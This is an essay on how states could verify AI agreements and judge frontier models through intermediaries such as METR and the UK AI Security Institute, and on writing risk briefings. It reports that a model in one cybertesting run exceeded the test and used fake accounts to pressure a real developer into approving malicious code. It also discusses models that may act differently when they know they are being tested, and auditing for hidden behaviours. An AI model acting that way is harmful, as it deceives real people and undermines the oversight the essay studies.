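The device does not need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, who could tamper with a chip during design or manufacture. Optical splitters would let the developer see exactly what the inspector receives. The device is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It also would not help with a data centre that the inspectors don't know exists.

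*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three use chips, network taps or sensors, and developers could probably get around these until the technology improves. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which states could begin using with little preparation. These are also the most plausible ways to find a hidden data centre, though nobody knows how reliable they would be if a government pressured its staff to keep quiet.

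People disagree about how well the nuclear comparison applies to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements and objective standards, while no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful effects in advance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Baker's more hopeful 2023 argument that checking AI agreements may be manageable if inspectors concentrate on things like chips.

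Both could be right, because they are about different facts. Inspectors may become able to confirm how much computation a developer used, which weights it tested and what they scored. Baker and colleagues accept that confirming these facts would not settle whether a rule based on them makes anyone safer. Barbados might one day confirm that a training run stayed below 10^27 operations, but it would still need someone to judge whether a model trained with that much computation was dangerous.

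## Choosing and checking a trusted intermediary

A government that can't judge a model on its own can rely on a trusted intermediary to see the confidential evidence and report a conclusion. Unlike an information barrier, which only reveals the answer to a question both sides agreed on beforehand, an intermediary can also notice a problem nobody asked about, weigh conflicting evidence and report how sure it is.

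In exchange, the government has to trust people's honesty and judgement, and judgement is hard to check in such a young field. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest experts can therefore disagree about the same evidence.

### What METR saw and the public did not

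In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models, including misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating by claiming, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment the company knows about.

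METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, read the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

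The reason for a low risk rating would matter a great deal to a state voting on the next model. If good training and monitoring keep the risk low, a stronger model with the same training and monitoring may be safe too, but the state can learn almost nothing about a stronger model from a rating that is low because the current model has limited ability.

The withheld examples also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached that view. A company has security reasons to withhold examples that expose a weakness in its monitoring, so even honest redaction can make a public report too reassuring.

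Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so they were checking Anthropic's reasoning more than its facts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

METR had much deeper access for its two assessments, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

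Anthropic's public report was more definite than the private version, describing AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out Anthropic's doubt, and a delegation whose vote depended on whether the factor had reached two would have wanted to know about that doubt.

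According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

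Six weeks earlier, Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders would have to trust only that the evaluators weren't lying and could judge the difficult questions themselves. The November assessment fell well short of that, through no fault of METR's, so its readers have to rely on METR's judgement, especially as METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

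### Four kinds of intermediary

Voting states could use a government institute, a non-profit evaluator such as METR, a commercial auditor or an international agency.

| | Government institute | Non-profit evaluator | Commercial auditor | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Takes no fees from developers, but its government may favour or dislike them | May depend on donors and on developers' goodwill | Developer usually pays | Members may pull in different directions |
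| Expertise | Strong where the government pays for it | Strong but thinly spread | Could grow quickly if audits became compulsory | Little of its own in frontier AI so far |
| Security | Can clear staff and hold classified material | Has to build its own protection | Has experience of confidential work in other industries | Has to trust staff of several nationalities |
| Legal powers | Whatever its own legislature grants | None beyond its contract | None beyond its contract, unless a law requires audits | Whatever a treaty grants, over states that have joined |
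| Answers to | Its own government | Its board and donors | Its client, and an accrediting body if one exists | All its member states |

Barbados would have a formal say only over the international agency, and no such agency inspects AI models yet. The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the closest to a ready-made intermediary. Its staff test models for dangerous abilities and attack their safeguards, often before release, as they did with Fable 5. But it relies on developers to cooperate and can lose access overnight, as it did in June 2026. The European Commission has legal powers the British institute lacks, but it too answers to its own members rather than to Barbados.

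Even a capable government tester can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as it normally did at the time, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code.

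The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and has stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests. In October, the institute and Anthropic simultaneously published separate analyses. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested, in which case their good results are weak evidence of how they will behave in use. Voters learn more from this open disagreement than they would from an agreed statement.

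*Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. An intermediary that holds several developers' secrets is a more attractive target than any one of those secrets would be alone, and a state-backed attacker would probably try harder than these did.

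### How much assurance an audit gives

Private auditors, commercial or non-profit, could keep voters from depending entirely on governments for expertise. Brundage and colleagues want such auditors to check developers' safety claims against confidential evidence. They propose four levels of assurance, intended to help readers judge how far to trust the result.

At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend that the companies closest to the frontier reach level 2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 still need research.

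METR's October review relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so it would be hard to place above level 1. The November assessments drew on extensive other data and come closer to level 2. A delegate who saw only that METR had "agreed the risk was low" both times would miss this difference. Intermediaries should therefore give voters a level with every conclusion, or at least say plainly where the evidence came from.

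Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. This would suit METR's October finding, which depended on the models' limited abilities. The finding should lapse once Anthropic has a substantially more capable model, and nobody should be able to cite it in a later vote.

The full audit report would go to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. A foreign government with a vote is in neither group, so it would have to negotiate for the full report or for the right to send someone to read it.

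They have a stake in their proposal, since some of them would do the work it recommends. The lead author works for AVERI, the auditor in the Gemini enclave pilot, and three others work for METR. But many of their safeguards would constrain auditors. One is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a poor auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American body that oversees accounting firms.

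### Libya's bomb designs

In 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites on behalf of its member states, had to report to them on bomb designs it could not show them. Libya had bought the designs from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, and handed them over after announcing in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Hart and Kile (2005) report in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles* that the papers included engineering drawings of weapon components and detailed notes on making them. By one account, they showed a bomb that China had tested in 1966 and that was compact enough to fit on a missile.

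In late January 2004, after reportedly difficult negotiations, the agency, Britain and the United States agreed to send all the weapon documents to the United States under the agency's seal. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it would learn little it could misuse. Because of the seal, the United States could not open the papers without the agency noticing. The agency also did not have to store them.

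By August, specialists were examining the papers. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) informed the board that forensic tests would help establish when the documents were printed and where the paper came from. It does not name the people who could read the designs, and it does not give the conditions for opening them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that these readers would be experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons, but a member state could not tell from the report whether any of them came from outside Britain and the United States. States setting up an AI intermediary should ask at the start who will be able to read sensitive material, which countries those people come from, and under what conditions they can open it.

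The agency's board of member states voted on 10 March. By then it had a report from the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, dated 20 February. According to Hart and Kile, he had told the board that:

- Libya had imported nuclear material and carried out a wide range of nuclear work since the early 1980s without reporting it
- it had not declared the places where it stored and processed the material
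- it had received at least one set of weapon designs from a foreign source in late 2001 or early 2002

The board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but praised it for cooperating. It asked ElBaradei to notify the UN Security Council "for information purposes only", as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* also records.

The members knew that the designs existed and roughly when Libya got them, so they could vote without reading them. This worked partly because the vote was about undeclared material and sites, which inspectors could describe openly. Inspectors found it harder to establish whether Libya had done anything with the designs. Libya said it had nobody competent to assess them, and inspectors found no sign of weapon work at the sites they visited. Even in August, the IAEA told the board that a credible assessment would benefit greatly from more information, including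 from whoever had supplied the designs. An AI intermediary should be equally ready to report that it doesn't have enough information to reach a conclusion.

The agency had also missed Libya's secret work on uranium enrichment for two decades, even though the country had been under a full inspection agreement since 1980. British and American intelligence officers visited Libyan scientists in October and December 2003, before Libya admitted anything to the agency. Inspectors who mainly check what a state declares can easily miss what it leaves out. On the day of the vote, Libya signed an additional agreement that gave inspectors more authority to look for undeclared sites.

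A reviewer who reads only the developer's own risk report has the same weakness. The seal transfers less well to AI models, because a company uses and changes its model every day, while a set of drawings can stay in a box.

### How intermediaries fail

Most of an intermediary's weaknesses leave some trace that an outsider can look for without seeing the secrets.

| Weakness | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
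| The developer pays | Fees or free services in the accounts; a new auditor soon after a critical report | Developers pay into a common fund, and the voting states choose the auditor |
| The developer can end access or veto a report | A review that started but never appeared | A public notice at the start of every review; access that the developer cannot end alone |
| The developer limits what the intermediary can publish | Firm conclusions with little published evidence | A statement of which conclusions depend on redacted evidence; a second reader who judges the redactions |
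| It shares the developer's nationality | It never contradicts the host state; its foreign colleagues lose access in a dispute | Members from several countries, some chosen by the other voting states |
| It has too little time | A "preliminary" verdict; no upper limit on what the model can do | No vote until the intermediary reports that it has finished |
| It sees only what the developer declares | All its evidence comes from the developer's own documents | The right to interview staff and run its own tests |

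METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) counts this as payment because the companies sell use of their models. Gyges also points to grant money that came indirectly from a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, and to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

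Evaluators need to use a model to test it, so free access is hard to avoid. It is less of a concern if a contract fixes the amount in advance, so that the developer can't reduce it after a critical report. The social ties are a more serious problem, because people may judge their friends too leniently without meaning to. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against the charge, but they aren't conclusive, since METR has so far agreed with the company's overall rating each time it reviewed the August report. A review by a second team from a different background would be a better test. Cotra makes a similar case for scientists outside the industry, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from faster development.

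Since 15 October, Anthropic has given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). This removes one of the main weaknesses of the earlier review. In September, when Anthropic's chief executive compared such evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, Gyges objected that a bank can't send its supervisors away, but Anthropic could ask METR to leave. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

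**Limits on publication.** In a March review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria. Voters would benefit if every redacted report were checked this way, because someone who has read the missing passages can tell them whether the company had a good reason to remove them. Someone other than the report's reviewer could also do this check, since the reviewer may not want to quarrel with the company that provides its access.

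**Shared nationality.** Like the leading American developers, METR and the American government's testing institute are subject to American law. In early 2005, American intelligence agencies concluded that a uranium compound recovered from Libya had come from North Korea. Hart and Kile report that IAEA scientists thought the test results pointed just as much to Pakistan. An all-American team might have reached the same view, but other governments would have been less likely to hear about it.

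An intermediary can have too little time to test a model before its release. In June, METR's *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from 38 of its hardest software tasks, but METR couldn't use them to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. More time alone might not have helped, because METR also had too few hard tasks. An intermediary needs time to run tests and steady funding to write new ones between releases.

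Publishing a dissent remedies several of these weaknesses, since a developer finds it harder to ignore an objection that everyone can read. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It also published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected from Anthropic, with an appendix on how the two versions differed, so readers could see what METR had thought before the company responded. But the dissent gave METR no power over the models. Voting states could give an intermediary some power by agreeing not to open a vote on deployment until the developer has answered the intermediary's objections in writing.

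### Testing the tester and sharing the appointment

Voting states can also check an intermediary's skill directly. A state could commission a few models with known hidden behaviours, like those in AuditBench, and mix them into the intermediary's ordinary work. An intermediary that missed most of them would deserve less trust when it reported finding none in a real model. The test would cover only the kinds of behaviour someone had thought to plant, but voters wouldn't need to understand the evidence.

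Voters could also compare reviewers' past reports with problems disclosed later. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months. Voters could check whether any outside reviews from those months covered the filter and, if so, how confident the reviewers were.

If the parties appointed the intermediary jointly, it would not belong to only one of them. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Bengio (2026), shows that many governments can at least agree to nominate experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, chose members of its advisory panel. But the panel gives only technical feedback, and advising on a published report requires far less trust than reading a developer's secrets. A panel of 30 would also be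 too large to share such secrets with.

A smaller panel could work similarly. The host state might choose two members and the other voting states two, and those four would choose a chair. All five would read the full evidence at the developer's offices and report a conclusion with its level of assurance, and any of them could publish a dissent. Barbados would rarely have a national on the panel, but it could help choose two of the five members, which would give it more influence than it has over METR or the British institute.

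The United States would probably insist on vetting anyone who read an American developer's secrets, and could use that power to exclude critics. The states could agree in advance that the United States may reject individual candidates but not keep the position vacant. If it rejected someone, the other states would name a replacement and delay the vote until that person had read the evidence.

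## Writing risk briefings for governments and citizens

A five-member panel could read all the evidence about a model, but the governments and citizens relying on the panel would read only a risk briefing, which summarizes the model's risks for decision-makers and leaves out hazardous detail. Several kinds of summary already exist, but most cover AI risk in general or one company's precautions, and a delegate would struggle to use any of them to decide how to vote.

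### What a usable briefing contains

Suppose several dozen states are about to vote on whether a company may offer a new model to the public through its own interface. The main worry is that the model could help someone start an epidemic. A usable briefing might fit on two pages. The entries below are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The decision | Whether the company may open the model to all customers on 1 March |
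| The options | Open it to everyone; open it to vetted users only; wait three months for a better safety filter |
| Chance of harm | Between 0.5% and 3% that, within a year, someone uses the model to cause an epidemic they could not have caused with existing tools |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths, probably in several countries |
| Kind of evidence | Two institutes' tests of the model; a laboratory trial in which novices used an older model; expert judgement about everything after the laboratory stage |
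| Dissent | One of the five panel members puts the chance above 5%, because testers had only nine days |
| What the panel withheld | The test questions and the prompts that got past the filter |
| Who saw it | All five panel members; no government |

The options matter because a yes-or-no question would leave out the possibility of opening the model only to vetted users. A delegate can see from the line on evidence where the estimate is weakest. Here, nobody has tested what happens after the laboratory stage, so two institutes' careful tests support only part of the conclusion.

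The briefing should also state whether the withheld evidence makes the risk look larger or smaller. METR showed with Anthropic's report that a reviewer can disclose this without revealing the evidence. Ministers and citizens can have versions of different lengths, but both should give the same range and dissent.

### Why "the risk is low" can fail

Suppose the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a delay would cause a loss of 10. The units could be money, lives or anything else, as long as both losses are measured in the same unit. If the chance of harm is *p*, releasing the model causes an average loss of 1,000 × *p*. Delaying causes a loss of 10, assuming the delay prevents the harm. The two losses are equal when *p* is 1%, so delaying is the better choice only when *p* is above 1%.

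Suppose the briefing says only that the risk is low, meaning 0.5% to 3%. The expected loss from releasing the model is then 5 to 30 units, which is between half and three times the loss from delay. Two delegates could therefore both accept the briefing and vote in opposite ways.

Knowing how likely each end of the range is would help voters decide. If the true chance is either 0.5% or 3%, delay is the better choice once a voter thinks the higher figure has more than a one in five chance of being right. At exactly one in five, release and delay both have an average loss of 10 units. A test that revealed the true figure would reduce the average loss to 6 units, because voters could release the model in the four cases out of five where the risk was 0.5% and delay only in the fifth. The test would therefore be worth running if the losses from running it and waiting for the result came to no more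 than 4 units. A briefing that mentions a test still under way should say how long it will take.

A risk estimate of "0.5% to 3%" can be precise enough for some countries and too vague for others. Suppose the harm being estimated would amount to 1,000 units for each country. A country whose hospitals would use the model immediately might expect to lose 40 units from a delay, and would vote for release at any risk below 4%. Barbados might expect to lose 2 and vote for delay at any risk above 0.2%. Both can decide from the range, but a country that expects to lose 10 can't, because its threshold of 1% falls inside it. Since briefing writers don't know what each country stands to lose from a delay, they should give the range and let the voters judge those losses.

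The threshold also depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk. If waiting three months for a better filter only halved the chance of harm, the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm without it were above 2%.

Many experts have good reason to dislike giving numbers for events that have never happened, since there is no settled method for estimating their probability. But calling a risk "low" also implies an estimate, and readers have to guess what it is. In 1951, American intelligence analysts warned policymakers of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, the probabilities they had meant ranged from 20% to 80%.

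Experts who won't give a figure may still be able to say whether the chance is above or below 1%. If three panel members say above and two say below, delegates learn more than they would if the panel had agreed on a rating of "low".

### The briefings that already exist

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to a standard reference. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, published in February (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the writers decided which comments to accept. This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, and drops subjects from the previous edition such as bias and privacy. It makes no policy recommendations. It came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a delegate could not have learned much about that model from it.

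The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel to serve in their personal capacity. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) allows no more than two members of the same nationality and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report and may not cover military uses of AI.

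In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. This is useful background for a vote on the imaginary model above, but a delegate can't use it to tell whether the chance is above 1%. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so a reader can't tell which points a particular member rejected.

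The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the first report. The panel also cites that report for one of its main themes, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may act too late. A government that finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two separate opinions.

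The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* scheduled 60 minutes for the presentation, then two hours of government speeches. "What we do with it is now up to all of us," Secretary-General António Guterres said at the report's launch, according to UN News (2026).

The delegates had no decision to make, and the meeting's formal product was a summary by its two chairs, published in September. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes, including closing divides between countries and protecting children. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that participants said very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They agreed more readily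 on wider access to the technology.

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could give the panel's work more influence. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review that September. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the panel's findings to guide those negotiations. Even then, governments would be agreeing on priorities, not making decisions about a particular AI model.

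Companies' own reports contain much more detail about particular models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, notes that this schedule doesn't match the company's releases, so a new model may come out between reports. The reports also aren't meant to block a release. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect most of the company's board. The trust can ask for an external review of a report and must approve the reviewers. It is therefore better placed than any foreign government to act on bad news.

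California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write two kinds of risk summary. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and outside evaluators' role in it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain these internal-use summaries through a records request. PolicyRisk adds that developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, but must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years.

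California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of a catastrophe, but doesn't specify how likely one must be. A summary can therefore comply with the law without telling voters whether the risk is above or below the 1% threshold.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers that sign must give the Commission's AI Office a full report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks.

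| Briefing | Who writes it | Who receives it | What the authors leave out | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Everyone | Policy advice; risks away from the frontier | None |
| UN panel's report | 40 scientists | UN members and the public | Policy advice; military uses | None yet |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The company | The public; fuller versions for some reviewers | Evidence that could help attackers or rivals | None directly; the trust may ask for a review |
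| SB 53 summaries | The developer | The public at deployment; a state office for internal use | Trade secrets and security details | No approval, but the state can fine a developer for misleading statements |
| EU model reports | The developer | The AI Office in full; sometimes the public in summary | From the public summary, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | No approval before sale, but the Commission can restrict the model afterwards |

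The two reports by independent experts are not tied to any decision, and the developers write the three that could affect a particular model. The EU report comes closest to what a voter needs, because its reader sees the full text and has power over the model. Barbados would receive at most the public summary.

### The bird flu papers

A dispute over two papers in 2011 and 2012 shows how hard it can be to publish a conclusion and withhold the method. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

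The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice, and the board read both papers in full. In late 2011 it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the particular mutations, so that nobody could repeat the work from the papers. The board could not enforce this, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

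Laboratories tracking bird flu in Asia and Africa needed the details to know which mutations to look for, and vaccine researchers needed them to test their products. But someone would have had to decide who qualified for access in dozens of countries, and then keep hundreds of readers from passing the details on. American laws on public records and export controls made this harder. In February 2012 a small group convened by the World Health Organization, mostly flu researchers and health officials, concluded that no workable system for restricting access could be ready soon and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

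The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. It gave several reasons:

- The revised papers made the danger clearer. Fouchier's ferrets had not died when they caught the virus through the air, which many readers of the first version had missed.
- The information no longer seemed likely to enable immediate misuse.
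- It could help countries to spot dangerous strains, and they might stop sharing virus samples if others withheld results from them.
- The government had just adopted a new policy for overseeing such research.

Fouchier still needed a Dutch export licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The board's first vote went wrong partly because even experts with the full text misread how deadly the virus was. A briefing on an AI model should state the chance of harm and the size of the harm separately. Outsiders could also see from the published votes that a third of the board still thought one paper too dangerous to publish, which a recommendation alone would have hidden.

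The comparison with AI is only partly discouraging. The flu laboratories needed to know the mutations to act, but a delegate voting on a model needs only the panel's conclusion. When a model finds a software flaw, though, the software's maintainers, like the flu laboratories, need the details to act. Anthropic built a channel for some maintainers in Project Glasswing. Anyone who plans to redact a briefing should set up such a channel beforehand, since the American government tried to create one afterwards in the flu case and failed.

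### How organisers brief citizens

Citizens can't spend months on a subject, so organisers have developed ways to inform them quickly. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people answers a survey and then receives a booklet, checked by advisers with opposing views, with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. A citizens' assembly or jury is usually smaller and lasts longer, and its members write recommendations together.

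Organisers have used such methods on AI several times.

In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute held two five-day citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 36 members in all. The jurors considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if doing so made it less accurate. Most preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

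Meta held its first Community Forum on generative AI in October 2023, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, met online. By the end, most participants in every country accepted that a chatbot could use a user's past conversations, and that it could seem human, as long as users knew. A later forum on AI agents included about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They were also fairly open to personalised AI if users could see and control what it remembered.

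For Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project in 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with the company's own. Participants did not hear from experts, so the process was closer to an opinion survey than to an informed jury.

Encouragingly, the jurors distinguished between uses of AI instead of judging it good or bad in general. Meta's second forum also shows that an organiser can reach people well outside the countries that build frontier models. But none of the organisers asked participants whether a company should release a dangerous model, and none relied on a briefing with secret evidence removed. The exercises are therefore weak evidence about how citizens would handle the vote on the imaginary model.

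### How much authority the results had

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers the Democracy Levels framework, a scale for grading how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process. The right-hand column applies the scale to a citizens' assembly on publishing a model's weights.

| Level | What has changed hands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
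| L1 | The public informs the decision | The company asks an assembly for advice and interprets it as it likes |
| L2 | The public writes the decision, subject to a veto | The assembly's rule applies unless the company rejects it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The public's decision binds | The company must follow the rule if it is feasible |
| L4 | Binding decisions start automatically | Every plan to publish weights triggers an assembly |
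| L5 | The public also controls the process | Democratic bodies decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums at L1 because the forums only inform the company's policies and products. They see Anthropic's exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. Anthropic adjusted the public's principles before training a research model on them, and later used one of the clauses to train a model it deployed. The British juries belong at L1 too, since the regulator used their findings when writing guidance but had not promised to follow them.

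Meta's representative forums had little power. Its Oversight Board has more, because it makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up. Ovadya and colleagues grade those decisions at L4, but the board's advice on broader policy at only L1. Meta never designed the board to represent its users.

Two of the paper's authors work at Meta and several others at an organisation that promotes such processes, so the low grade for Meta's forums is more convincing than it would be from a rival. The framework also measures quality separately from power. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level while participants are poorly informed can bind everyone to a bad decision. They ask whether participants' information came from experts, the existing authority, the people most affected and powerful groups whose cooperation is needed. For a frontier model, the existing authority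 is the developer, which has the most relevant information and the strongest interest in the result.

On the same scale, a briefing for an L1 forum can be rough because the company can correct a mistake. The range, the dissent and the list of withheld evidence matter much more at L3, where nobody can correct one. An organiser should be able to show that its briefings work at L1 before anyone relies on them at L3.

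### Whoever writes the briefing

Critics object that when people vote based on a briefing, its writer effectively decides the result. Good evidence shows that wording alone can change people's choices. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were worded in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a gamble. Only 22% chose the certain option when the same options were worded in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die.

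Organisers can also influence a group's conclusions by choosing who speaks. After the bird flu board reversed itself, one of its members, Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had picked the speakers and agenda for the March meeting to produce the outcome they wanted. Citizens meeting for a weekend have more reason to suspect this than experts on a standing board. Governments face the same problem. When the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI in September 2026, the speakers included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Council's members therefore heard about frontier models partly from the people who sell them, although Bengio also spoke and was more critical of the companies.

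Rival briefings are a remedy for slanted wording. Two teams with opposing views could read the same evidence, agree on a page of facts that includes the range for the chance of harm, and then each write a page of argument. This would expose a trick like the one in the disease experiment, because one team would count the lives saved and the other the deaths. Rival briefings cost more than a single briefing, and they can make a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one. The teams should therefore state on the agreed page how many of the experts who saw the evidence hold each view.

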